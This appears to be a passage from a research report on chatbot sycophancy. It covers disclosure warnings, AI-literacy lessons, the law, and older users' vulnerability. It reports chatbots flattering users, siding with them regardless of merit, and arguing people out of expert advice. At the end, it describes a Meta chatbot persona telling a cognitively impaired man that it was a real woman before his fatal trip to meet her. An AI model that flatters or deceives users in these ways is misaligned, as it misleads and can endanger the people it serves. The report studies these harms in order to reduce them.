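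The content of a disclosure matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave everyone the same chatbot, and people resisted it only when they knew its aim. This doesn't show that the sycophancy banners failed because they were vague, since Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general. But their warning mentioned motives, while the banners described only behaviour. Campbell and Kirmani's shoppers also became warier after reminders of motives, but not after reminders of tactics.

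Lack of novelty explains the AI label's failure very well, because nearly everybody already knew they were talking to an AI. It explains the failure of the sycophancy banners less well. The banners lowered people's trust, so people must have learned something from them or at least been reminded of it. A warning can also work without giving people new information. Most Americans have probably heard that chatbots can be biased, and Orchinik and Rand's warning still helped them.

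The subject of the conversation may also help explain why warnings work in some studies and not in others, but two studies count against it as the main explanation. People may find it easier to discount an argument about housing policy than a judgement of how they treated a friend. Yet Smith and colleagues' interface protected people who were seeking everyday advice. And according to Ibrahim and colleagues, an experiment by Marvel and Ju, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions.

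The results line up better with whether the chatbot was telling people what they wanted to hear:

| Subject | Chatbot pursued its own position | Chatbot took the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Influence fell by about half (Orchinik and Rand; Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No reduction in overconfidence (Marvel and Ju) |
| Personal matters | Influence fell by 78% (Smith and colleagues) | No reliable reduction (Ibrahim and colleagues) |

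A plausible reason for this pattern is that Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against almost everyone's initial opinion, except for people near the middle of the scale. Someone whose opinion is disputed already has some counter-arguments, and a warning gives her an excuse to use them. Someone whose chatbot has just agreed that she was right to exclude a friend from a party has no such arguments at hand. To resist, she would have to make the case against herself, and if she succeeded, she would find that she owes her friend an apology.

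The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued for its assigned policy whether or not the person already supported it. If people are reluctant to question messages they welcome, the disclosure's effect should have varied with their initial support, but they found no sign of this for anger or for mental arguing. However, supporting a flat tax is not much like hoping to hear that a quarrel was the other person's fault. The labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop also complicate the explanation. They revealed a commercial motive for recommendations that people had not asked to hear, yet had little effect, perhaps because most people had no favourite book to choose instead.

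The existing experiments can't show whether a warning's effect depends on what it discloses or on what the user wants to hear. The warnings that clearly worked disclosed motives or aims, and the chatbots in those studies promoted a particular position. The sycophancy banners described behaviour, and the chatbot took the user's side. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting an equally frank notice on a flattering chatbot, such as "We have instructed this chatbot to take your side, whatever you did". If people still came away feeling vindicated, the wish to be right would be the better explanation. If they didn't, the banners were probably not frank enough.

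### What the law requires

Most current rules concern telling users that they are talking to an AI, the disclosure that had the least effect in these experiments. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their AI label to follow this rule and ran their experiment in the week before it took effect.

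California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The reminder addresses prolonged use more than flattery, and none of these experiments tested anything like it. A New York Senate bill from the 2025–2026 session, S9051-B, would instead prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors, and so would not rely on young users to protect themselves.

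Rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves still have a purpose. A caller or a stranger on a dating site may be a chatbot, and people can't take that into account unless they know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr limit their conclusion to people who knowingly talk to a chatbot and say that their results do not show whether labels are useful in social media feeds. But someone who opens ChatGPT on purpose already knows it is a chatbot, so she learns nothing new from the label.

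Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising as a better model, though it does not cover chatbots. It requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main logic of the targeting. A similar rule for chatbots could require companies to disclose when they have instructed a model to promote a product or policy. Such a rule would depend on honest reporting, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that the disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

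A rule of this kind would suit paid steering much better than sycophancy. If the owner of a writing app tells its chatbot to call every first chapter promising, the owner can disclose that instruction. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update mentions no such instruction. In that case, a company could disclose a measurement, such as how often its chatbot sides with people whom others judged to be in the wrong. Users could then judge roughly how much to discount the chatbot's agreement, which they can't do from a warning that it "may agree with you". None of these experiments tested this kind of disclosure.

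Repetition could weaken any of these notices. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study saw the card once, for at least ten seconds, before a conversation they were paid to have. Someone who uses a chatbot every day would see it hundreds of times a year and would probably soon learn to click past it.

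## Whether advertising literacy and AI literacy help

Users have to see a warning every time, and they may soon learn to ignore it. A lesson could last longer, because people can take what they know about how advertisers or chatbots work into any conversation. Teachers have taught advertising literacy for decades and have recently begun to teach AI literacy. Research on advertising suggests that people can learn such lessons well and still not use them.

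### Knowing what an advertisement is for

Advertising literacy is the ability to recognise advertising, understand its aim and tactics, and apply that understanding when exposed to it. Researchers long concentrated on recognition and understanding, which they could test with a questionnaire. *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects* (Rozendaal, Lapierre, van Reijmersdal and Buijzen, 2011) calls this knowledge conceptual advertising literacy and argues that it does little by itself to make children less susceptible to advertising. The paper proposes also measuring children's critical attitude to advertising, such as general scepticism or dislike, and whether they use what they know while looking at an advertisement.

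Suppose a nine-year-old is playing an online game in which a cartoon bear collects a brand of cereal. She can tell her teacher that advertisements make people buy things, and she may also think that they are often untrue. But to use this knowledge, she has to realise while playing that the bear is there to sell her cereal.

Rozendaal and colleagues think this seldom happens because modern advertising appeals mainly to feelings, and children who are having fun don't give it much thought. Using conceptual knowledge takes effort, whereas a dislike of advertising may work with very little. Children also need inhibitory control, the ability to hold back their first response long enough to think, which Hoek and colleagues (2020) found important in countering the effects of advertising. An adult enjoying a chatbot's praise may be in much the same position as the girl with the bear.

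### Do children who understand advertising resist it?

Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2009) surveyed 296 children aged 8 to 12 for *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products?* They tested whether understanding advertising weakened the link between how much television advertising the children saw and how much they wanted the advertised products. Understanding that advertisements try to persuade people weakened the link, but only from about the age of ten.

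Other studies have had conflicting results. Robertson and Rossiter (1974) found that children with more advertising literacy wanted the products less, while Christenson (1982) found that they wanted them more. Mallinckrodt and Mizerski (2007) found no relationship among young children who played a game advertising a breakfast cereal. The researchers defined literacy in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in surveys, since a child who watches a lot of advertisements may both learn more about them and want more toys.

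In *Does Advertising Literacy Mediate the Effects of Advertising on Children?*, Livingstone and Helsper (2006) reviewed the evidence on food advertising and found no good support for the assumption that teenagers are less affected than young children because they know more about advertising. They suggest that celebrities and bright images persuade young children, while arguments persuade teenagers. The comparison between age groups is rough, because studies of different ages often measured different outcomes.

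Jeong, Cho and Hwang (2012), in *Media Literacy Interventions*, combined the results of 51 programmes on media literacy, a broader subject that includes advertising, and found an average benefit of d = 0.37. Programmes with more sessions worked better, while those that covered more components worked less well. However, the average mixes what people knew and thought about the media with how they behaved, so it can't show that people who learned more were also harder to persuade. According to CcaM, a Dutch research centre on children and the media, Rozendaal's doctoral thesis concluded that children need help using their literacy as well as acquiring it.

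### The fake stockbroker

One of the best demonstrations that advertising literacy can help involved adults. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish legitimate authorities in advertisements, who have real expertise in the product (such as a racing cyclist recommending a bicycle), from illegitimate ones, who only appear to have it (such as an actor in a white coat recommending a painkiller).

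In the first of three experiments, the training made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate authorities more persuasive, so the students had learned to tell the two apart rather than simply becoming more suspicious. In the second experiment, the benefit extended to advertisements not used in the training. It also lasted beyond the training session and occurred outside the laboratory.

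The third experiment tested whether people need to feel vulnerable before they will use such a lesson. The researchers only told some students that they could be taken in. Others gave their opinion of an advertisement featuring a supposed stockbroker. The researchers then told them that he was a fake, and that anyone who had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing had been fooled. Training worked best for the students who had seen this evidence of their own mistake.

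People tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. Someone who believes this can agree with a lesson on manipulation but see no need to apply it. A personal demonstration makes the belief harder to hold. This may explain why Yun and colleagues' participants all saw their conversations differently once they learned what the chatbot had been trying to do with each of them. The participants who read Ibrahim and colleagues' banners about sycophancy had no such evidence about themselves.

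The advertising experiments measured what students thought of advertisements, not what they later bought. The students could also apply a rule, asking whether a stockbroker in an advertisement knew anything about the product, but praise from a chatbot rarely contains such a clue.

### A short text about ChatGPT

Lessons about AI should likewise help students reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers without also rejecting the right ones. Puppart and Aru (2025) measured both in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 final-year students at Estonian secondary schools to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how ChatGPT predicts text, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely.

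The students then tried to solve eight maths puzzles. For each puzzle, they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution and decided whether to accept it. Four of the solutions were correct and four were wrong. Some of the mistakes were obvious. In one solution, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted that answer.

Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, while those who had read the short one accepted 55.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few students, a difference of this size was unlikely to be. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, runs from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13. The longer text more clearly reduced acceptance of correct solutions, from 80.9% to 63.2%.

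Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general distrust of ChatGPT, because distrust should have reduced acceptance of the wrong solutions too. But acceptance of wrong solutions did fall a little, and the study is too small to show that it fell by less than acceptance of correct ones. Students who took longer to decide rejected more wrong solutions but also more correct ones, so the extra time may not reflect more careful thinking.

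The researchers excluded another five students for spending less than 30 seconds on the longer text. A teacher can't exclude pupils who skim it, so the same text would probably do even less in a classroom. But short lessons don't always fail. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

### Two hours of practice

A longer lesson with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils, most aged 13 to 15. Seventy-six had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups, they had predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, then tried it and judged the answer, so they found out at once whether they were right. They revised the prompt if necessary.

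Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop were less likely to accept these poor prompts. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils (d = 0.80). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were modestly better.

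The table shows how often students accepted good and poor material for each lesson. A larger gap between the two rates means students were better at telling good material from poor.

| What students were offered | Lesson | Accepted when good | Accepted when poor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's solutions | Short introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| ChatGPT's solutions | Text on AI literacy | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
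| Suggested prompts | None | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
| Suggested prompts | Two-hour workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |

The text seems to have narrowed the gap and the workshop seems to have widened it, but neither change is certain. Clerc and colleagues tested whether the workshop affected poor prompts more than good ones and found no significant difference. Pupils judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, which is better evidence for the workshop.

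The results may overstate the workshop's benefit, because timetables determined which classes attended. 27 pupils who attended also missed the test. Clerc and colleagues tested the pupils only once, and they explicitly left detecting sycophancy out of the workshop, so a pupil who can spot an incomplete answer about magnets may still believe a chatbot that overpraises her essay.

Practice may also teach little if the AI does the correcting. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people discussed false claims with a corrective chatbot over four weeks. Their accuracy improved greatly with its help, but when they judged new items alone, they did worse as the weeks went by. Tiredness may explain some of the drop within each session, but they showed no sign of having learned the chatbot's skill.

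### Training against sycophancy

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested training on sycophancy itself. They recruited 60 adults with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o, and then made a final ranking. They did this twice before the training and twice afterwards.

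All participants watched a short video that introduced AI literacy and mentioned sycophancy. Some then watched a second video with general advice on writing clear prompts. The others learned more about how chatbots agree with users and how to reduce this, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

The training on sycophancy did not detectably improve people's final rankings or reduce how often the chatbot's advice repeated wrong items from a participant's first ranking. It did make the chatbot less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the participant had, cutting the odds to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). The trained group's rankings had matched the chatbot's more closely to begin with, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal.

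The trial compared two kinds of training. Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the trial can't show whether hearing about it is better than nothing, but it shows how training can change a conversation without improving the decision. A user who hides her own ranking gives the chatbot less to copy, but she still has to recognise better advice. Koyuturk and colleagues also suggest that the chatbot may repeat a user's errors because they are prominent in the conversation, rather than from a tendency to please. If so, lessons about flattery would address only part of the problem.

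### Literate users who rely on AI more

People who think they understand AI are not necessarily harder to influence. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 407 British adults read about an invented city that needed flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. After talking to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, they decided again.

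Of the participants who had approved the budget, 54% to 60% switched to rejecting it, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. Some versions praised the user's question and added emojis, and some explained the arguments in terms of the user's job or hobbies. Neither feature detectably changed people's decisions, and each, when used alone, made the assistant less effective at lowering people's confidence in the experts.

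Participants also rated their familiarity with seven AI-related items. Those who reported more familiarity trusted the assistant's competence less, but were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, which the assistant had argued was too high. Yazan and colleagues suggest that AI-literate users may overrate their ability to judge the assistant's advice, or may follow it for strategic reasons, but they tested neither explanation. The budget decision had no right answer, so users who followed the assistant were not necessarily mistaken. Participants' ratings of their own familiarity may also reflect confidence more than knowledge.

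Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people using ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those with more AI literacy did so by a wider margin. This resembles the third-person effect, since a user who knows about sycophancy may assume that it happens to less informed people rather than to them. A course that leaves students feeling like experts could therefore do some harm unless it also shows them their own mistakes.

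AI literacy looks more helpful when studies test what people know. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions lowered people's trust in chatbots. People who did well on an objective measure of AI literacy also became more confident in deciding when to rely on AI, while those who did poorly lost more trust and gained no such confidence. Greater confidence doesn't show that the first group made more accurate decisions, but it does suggest that the warning did more than worry them. The information did not change the preference for chatbots over search engines for emotional companionship, where users may especially welcome flattery.

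Knowledge of the subject also helps, though perhaps not by much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on a task about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without explaining it, the tutors answered incorrectly 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%. Some would have made mistakes anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions did better on these questions.

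### What carries over from advertising

An advertisement usually has a clear beginning and end and often carries a logo, so a child can learn to recognise one. People also lose very little by dismissing advertisements without judging each one on its merits. A woman who ignores every advertisement for washing machines, for example, can read about washing machines elsewhere. A general dislike of advertising can therefore be a useful defence that takes hardly any thought.

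Flattery in a chatbot's answer is not clearly separated from the useful content. A sentence praising a business plan may sit between a correct explanation of the tax rules and a sensible warning about insurance. A user who dismisses the whole answer loses the tax and insurance advice, and may also give up a good plan if the praise was deserved. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that rejecting correct AI advice, which fewer researchers have studied, can be as harmful as accepting wrong advice.

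General distrust is also a poor way to catch mistakes. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the task. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Asking the AI for explanations may not help either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

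The method of Sagarin and colleagues, which taught people a distinction and then showed them that they had missed it, is probably the part of advertising research that carries over best to chatbots. A teacher could have students give a chatbot a story of their own and a version with the ending ruined, then compare the praise. Students who had believed the praise for the original would see that it was less informative than they thought. But the teacher would also have to show them that the original might still be good. Otherwise they could give up on it, like the Reddit user who abandoned a project after learning that ChatGPT's encouragement was intentional.

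To judge such a lesson, researchers would need an independent measure of each story's quality, such as ratings from several editors. Suppose that before the lesson, students believe the chatbot's praise for 90% of good stories and 80% of bad ones. If those figures fall to 60% and 50%, the students have become more suspicious but no better at telling the stories apart. If they fall to 85% and 45%, the lesson has worked. A questionnaire about trust could show the same fall in both cases.

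If a chatbot praises every story, even a good lesson can't make its praise informative. A student would have to ignore the praise and reread the story, or show it to someone who will be frank.

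## Whether older users are more or less protected

Teenagers took both the two-hour workshop on language models and the short lesson on ChatGPT. Unlike them, a 78-year-old woman who starts using a chatbot has decades of experience with salespeople and with miracle cures that didn't work. But she may also find it harder than she once did to follow a long answer while working out what is wrong with it.

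### What age might add and take away

If people learn about persuasion over a lifetime, as Friestad and Wright proposed, older users should recognise more tactics than younger ones. But they may be less able to use what they know, because doing so takes attention. Campbell and Kirmani's busy shoppers had too little attention left to consider a salesperson's motives. Thinking speed and working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it, tend to decline with age. An older user in a quick conversation may therefore have the same difficulty as a busy shopper, even when she is doing nothing else.

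Both predictions could be true of the same person. She might recognise a "today only" offer immediately because she has seen many, but miss a chatbot's habit of agreeing with her because she would have to piece it together over several weeks. People may also learn less from years of being customers than they seem to. In the experiment with free chocolates, the people who responded to the man's motive were those who had worked in sales.

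Loneliness, illness and unfamiliarity with chatbots are separate influences from age, though people often think of them as part of growing old. A lonely man of 30 may want a chatbot's approval more than a sociable woman of 80 does. Florida State University's *Are seniors more vulnerable to fraud?* cites research in which depression, unmet social needs and financial dissatisfaction were important risk factors for the financial exploitation of older people. In one of the studies, middle-aged people were at greater risk than older ones, and cognitive ability did not predict who became a victim. In another, people with dementia were at greater risk.

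### Slightly more trusting, especially when there is reason for doubt

*Neural and behavioral bases of age differences in perceptions of trust* (Castle, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2012) tested whether older people miss signs of dishonesty. According to UCLA Health's *Why older adults become fraud victims more often*, the researchers showed 30 photographs of faces, chosen to look trustworthy, neutral or untrustworthy, to 119 adults aged 55 to 84 and 24 younger adults with an average age of 23. The two groups rated the trustworthy and neutral faces similarly, but the older group rated the untrustworthy faces as more trustworthy and more approachable than the younger group did.

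The researchers then scanned the brains of 23 older and 21 younger adults while they rated faces. In the younger adults, untrustworthy faces produced a strong response in the anterior insula, a region that helps produce gut feelings. The response in the older adults was much weaker. This fits the ratings, but it doesn't show that the weaker response caused them. The researchers also didn't test whether the people in the photographs were dishonest, and someone with an insincere smile may be honest.

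A later study, *Age-Related Differences in Amygdala Activation Associated With Face Trustworthiness*, found the age difference for faces that looked ambiguously untrustworthy, so older people may notice the obvious cases as well as younger people do. A text-only chatbot has no face. Companion apps often give their characters faces, but companies are unlikely to choose untrustworthy-looking ones, and Castle and colleagues found no age difference for faces that look trustworthy.

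*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Age-Related Differences in Trust* (Bailey and Leon, 2019) combined 38 data sets on many kinds of trust. Older adults were more trusting than young adults, with a Hedges' g of 0.22. This difference is small by the usual convention, though Bailey and Leon call it moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average older adult is more trusting than about 59% of young adults.

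The age difference in trust varied with the available signs of trustworthiness. It was 0.33 when the signs were negative, 0.31 when they were neutral, and 0.15, which was not statistically significant, when they were positive. With positive or neutral signs, older adults were more trusting only in ways that did not involve money. With negative signs, they were more trusting whether or not money was involved, in both their behaviour and what they said.

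Older users may take less notice than younger ones of a warning that a chatbot flatters people, because the warning is a negative sign. This is a guess based on research on trust between people, and older people may not extend the same goodwill to a machine.

### Damage that weakens doubt

A small average difference can hide a few people with a serious problem. In *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt*, Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2012) studied 18 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the lower middle of the frontal lobes. The researchers theorise that people believe an idea as soon as they understand it, and need this area to mark it as false afterwards. If so, people with damage there should understand a misleading advertisement but fail to doubt it.

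The comparison groups were 21 patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex and 10 people without brain damage. Everyone read a booklet of advertisements based on real ones that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had ruled misleading. One was for "American Quality" luggage made in Mexico. Three of the six advertisements that counted ended with a disclaimer. One of these presented a painkiller as free of the usual side effects but ended with a warning that it could cause nausea.

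Participants then put the booklet away and marked what they believed about each product. The researchers converted the marks to a scale from 1 (belief in the misleading claim) to 7 (disbelief).

| Group | Average age | Disbelief, no disclaimer | Disbelief, with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | 60.4 | 3.24 | 4.54 |
| Damage outside the prefrontal cortex | 50.2 | 4.86 | 5.64 |
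| No brain damage | 60.7 | 4.83 | 5.37 |

Across all six advertisements, the patients with ventromedial damage were more credulous than either comparison group by more than one standard deviation. They were of normal intelligence, with an average IQ of 108.5, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a serious memory or reading problem. Even with a disclaimer, they were slightly less sceptical than the other groups were without one, though this comparison is rough because the products differed. They were also somewhat more willing to buy, averaging 4.17 on a scale where 5 meant unlikely, compared with 4.70 for people without brain damage.

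Asp and colleagues suggest that older people fall for fraud because this part of the brain tends to deteriorate in old age, but their experiment did not test that. They excluded people with dementia and found no relationship between age and credulity, although 49 people with average ages between 50 and 61 provide a weak test of ageing. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a person can lose the capacity for doubt while remaining clever and well informed. A relative may therefore be wrong to assume that a woman can see through a sales pitch because she is "still sharp".

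### Warnings that people remember as recommendations

A person can also believe a warning and then forget it. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues, 2005), 32 students and 32 adults aged 71 to 86 saw health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel". Each claim appeared for five seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false". Participants saw some claims once and others three times, always with the same verdict. Half an hour or three days later, they saw the claims again, mixed with new ones, and said whether each was true, false or new.

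The table shows how often people remembered a "false" claim as true.

| Group and delay | After one warning | After three warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, half an hour | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, three days | 28% | 40% |
| Students, three days | 24% | 14% |

Repeating the warning that a claim was false helped older adults half an hour later. After three days, they were most likely to believe the claims they had heard called false most often, while repetition still helped the students.

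Skurnik and colleagues explain this by two kinds of memory. Repeating a claim makes it familiar, and that familiarity outlasts the memory of where the claim came from and whether somebody rejected it, especially in older people. Someone who finds a claim familiar but can't remember why tends to assume it is true, which is sensible if most of what they hear is true. The older adults had clearly taken in the warnings, since they did better with three than with one on the same day, but they forgot them afterwards.

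In a second experiment, with 31 older adults and 51 younger ones, some participants saw a claim twice with question marks after it and were told it was false only when they saw it a third time. Twenty minutes later, the older adults remembered 35% of these claims as true, compared with 24% of the false claims they had seen only once. Correcting a claim after it has become familiar may therefore be too late.

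The samples were small, particularly in the first experiment, where the researchers split the 32 older adults between two delays. The task was also a hard one, with 36 unfamiliar claims and verdicts that stayed on the screen for a second and a half. A daughter who telephones to say that a supplement is a swindle makes a stronger impression. (The researchers did not want to spread false medical information, so all the claims were in fact true according to reputable health websites.)

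The result points to a danger in the conversation itself. Suppose a man believes that a herb cures arthritis, and a chatbot agrees for three replies before correcting him in the fourth. A week later, he may remember reading about the herb and arthritis but not the correction. Similarly, he might remember that someone called his memoir moving but forget that the praise came from a chatbot that calls everything moving. The result doesn't predict that a banner about sycophancy will backfire, because such a banner warns about a source and repeats no false claim.

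Younger people have similar lapses. *Clinically studied or clinically proven* (2023) tested memory for advertisements that described a product as "clinically studied" or "clinically proven". Younger and older adults both remembered this detail poorly and were more likely to remember a product as proven than as studied.

### Who loses money to fraud

Despite these weaknesses, Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014), in their review *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence*, found no clear sign that older people fall for fraud more often than younger ones. Some evidence suggested that older people were victims less often across all kinds of consumer fraud combined, but they thought the methods behind it too weak to rely on. They concluded that it was premature to call fraud either more or less common among older people.

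They also suggest why laboratory results might mislead. Older people have more experience, and they differ from younger people in their goals, income, shopping habits and willingness to take risks. Some of these differences protect people without making them better at spotting fraud. For example, someone who never shops online can't lose money to a fake online shop, even if they would be easily fooled by one.

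A survey about the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic came closer to separating exposure from gullibility. Toomey (2023), in *The Age of Fraud*, asked 364 Americans aged 65 or over and 388 aged 25 to 35 whether they had met certain common scams, such as offers of early access to a vaccine, and whether they had clicked on a link, paid money or given personal information. In the younger group, 12% had done so, compared with 4% of the older group. Scammers had approached the two groups about equally often, and among the people they had approached, 19% of the younger group and 7% of the older group had done one of these things.

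Toomey recruited both groups through websites where people do small online tasks for money. A 70-year-old who earns money this way is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age. People also could not report being cheated if they did not realise it had happened, and failing to realise may be more common among those with failing memories.

Other research disagrees about whether older people are more likely to become victims once a fraudster targets them. DeLiema and colleagues (2018) cite evidence that older Americans were more likely to be targeted and more likely to lose money when they were. *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud* also concludes that fraudsters target older people more, but finds them no more likely to become victims after accounting for this.

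Official figures show more clearly that how often people lose money is separate from how much they lose. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) covers 2024 fraud reports. People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 421,031 reports, of which 109,580 (26%) mentioned a loss. Among people of all ages who reported a fraud that year, 38% had lost money, according to the FTC.

When older people did lose money, they lost more. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts the median reported loss for 2024 at about $417 for people in their twenties, $1,000 for people in their seventies and more than $1,600 for people of 80 and over. It points out that older people tend to have more to lose.

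Most of the money older people report losing to fraud comes from a few very large losses. In 2024 they reported losing nearly $2.4 billion, an average of about $22,000 per report of a loss, which is many times the typical amount. In 2025 the total reached about $3 billion, five times the 2020 figure. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6% of the older victims had lost $100,000 or more, and they accounted for 70% of the money.

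These figures come from people who chose to report, so they are a poor guide to how many people fraudsters deceive. The FTC cites an estimate that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. It also found that older people are much more likely than younger ones to report a fraud that cost them nothing. The gap between 26% and 38% could therefore mean that older people resist fraud better, or that more of them report suspicious phone calls.

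The difference between older and younger people also depends on the kind of fraud. Older people were less likely than younger people to report losing money to online shopping fraud, but five times as likely to report losing it to fake technical support. They were also much more likely to report losses to romance scams, false prizes and people pretending to be from the government. In several of these frauds, the fraudster gains the victim's trust through conversation, which makes them the closest comparison in the figures to a flattering chatbot. But a chatbot that praises a business plan may be neither lying nor trying to steal, so these rates can't be used to measure susceptibility to sycophancy.

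Older people can also recognise a falsehood without acting on that knowledge. Lyons (2026), in *Misinformation and the Aging American*, found that older Americans read and share more material from unreliable sources, although they often identify false claims correctly in surveys and have relatively high news literacy. Lyons attributes this to their motives and circumstances rather than to simple cognitive decline. An older user might likewise know that a chatbot flatters people and keep talking to it because she likes the company.

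### What the chatbot experiments can show about people over 70

Older people have had less practice with chatbots. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in early 2025, 58% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 or over. The gap may well have narrowed since. Younger readers were better than older ones at recognising the sponsored article about mobile banking, even though the older readers had more years of experience with advertisements, so familiarity with a new kind of selling seems to matter.

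The experiments on sycophancy mostly tested young or middle-aged adults. The students who repaired programs and the people who judged pairs of replies for signs of manipulation were all under 30. The average ages in the two experiments in Cheng and colleagues' preprint were 37.9 and 35.6. In Ibrahim and colleagues' test of warning labels, 59.9% of participants were between 25 and 44, and the paper reports no results by age.

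Cheng and colleagues checked whether sycophancy affected some people more than others. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed the results, and no trait significantly altered the effect of sycophancy on how people saw the chatbot. They conclude that anyone can be susceptible. That is a fair conclusion for people of working age, but the study provides very little evidence about people over 70, because it probably included so few of them.

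Some rough arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose that 20 of the 800 people in the live-chat experiment were over 70, with ten using each chatbot. Ratings of how far people felt in the right had a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points, so for these 20 people:

standard error = 1.6 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.72

The 95% interval for people over 70 would extend about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate. If that estimate matched the overall effect of 1.03 points, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 2.4. The experiment could not distinguish between sycophancy having no effect on this group and having more than twice the overall effect. In either case, a test for differences by age would probably not detect one.

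Recruiting more people over 70 from the same websites would narrow the interval, but the sample would still include only people who fill in online surveys for money. It would miss people who can no longer manage a password but may talk to a chatbot every evening on a device that a relative set up.

### Ageing, illness and generation

Even with a good sample, a difference between users of 25 and 75 could have several causes. Normal ageing slows thinking even in healthy people. Cognitive impairment, for instance from dementia or a stroke, goes beyond this, and many old people never have it while some younger people do. People born in 1951 also grew up without computers, which could make a difference regardless of any changes in their brains.

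A single survey can't separate the effects of ageing from those of generation, because everyone who is 75 in 2026 was born in about 1951. Researchers could follow the same people for twenty years, but the chatbots would change in the meantime. They could also compare people who are 75 now with people who are 75 in 2046, many of whom will have used chatbots since their fifties. If the later group noticed flattery more often, either their longer experience or changes in the chatbots might explain it.

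Cognitive impairment is easier to control for. Researchers could give participants a short cognitive test, ask how often they use chatbots and how lonely they are, and then compare older and younger people who are similar on all three. They would also have to measure separately whether participants notice flattery, how much they trust the chatbot and what they decide, because an older group might be quicker to say that a chatbot is flattering them and still be more inclined to follow its advice.

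People with cognitive impairment may also not realise that they are talking to a chatbot, which the experiments assume participants know. In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot persona had flirted with him, assured him that it was a real woman and given him an address in New York. He fell on his way to meet her and died of his injuries.

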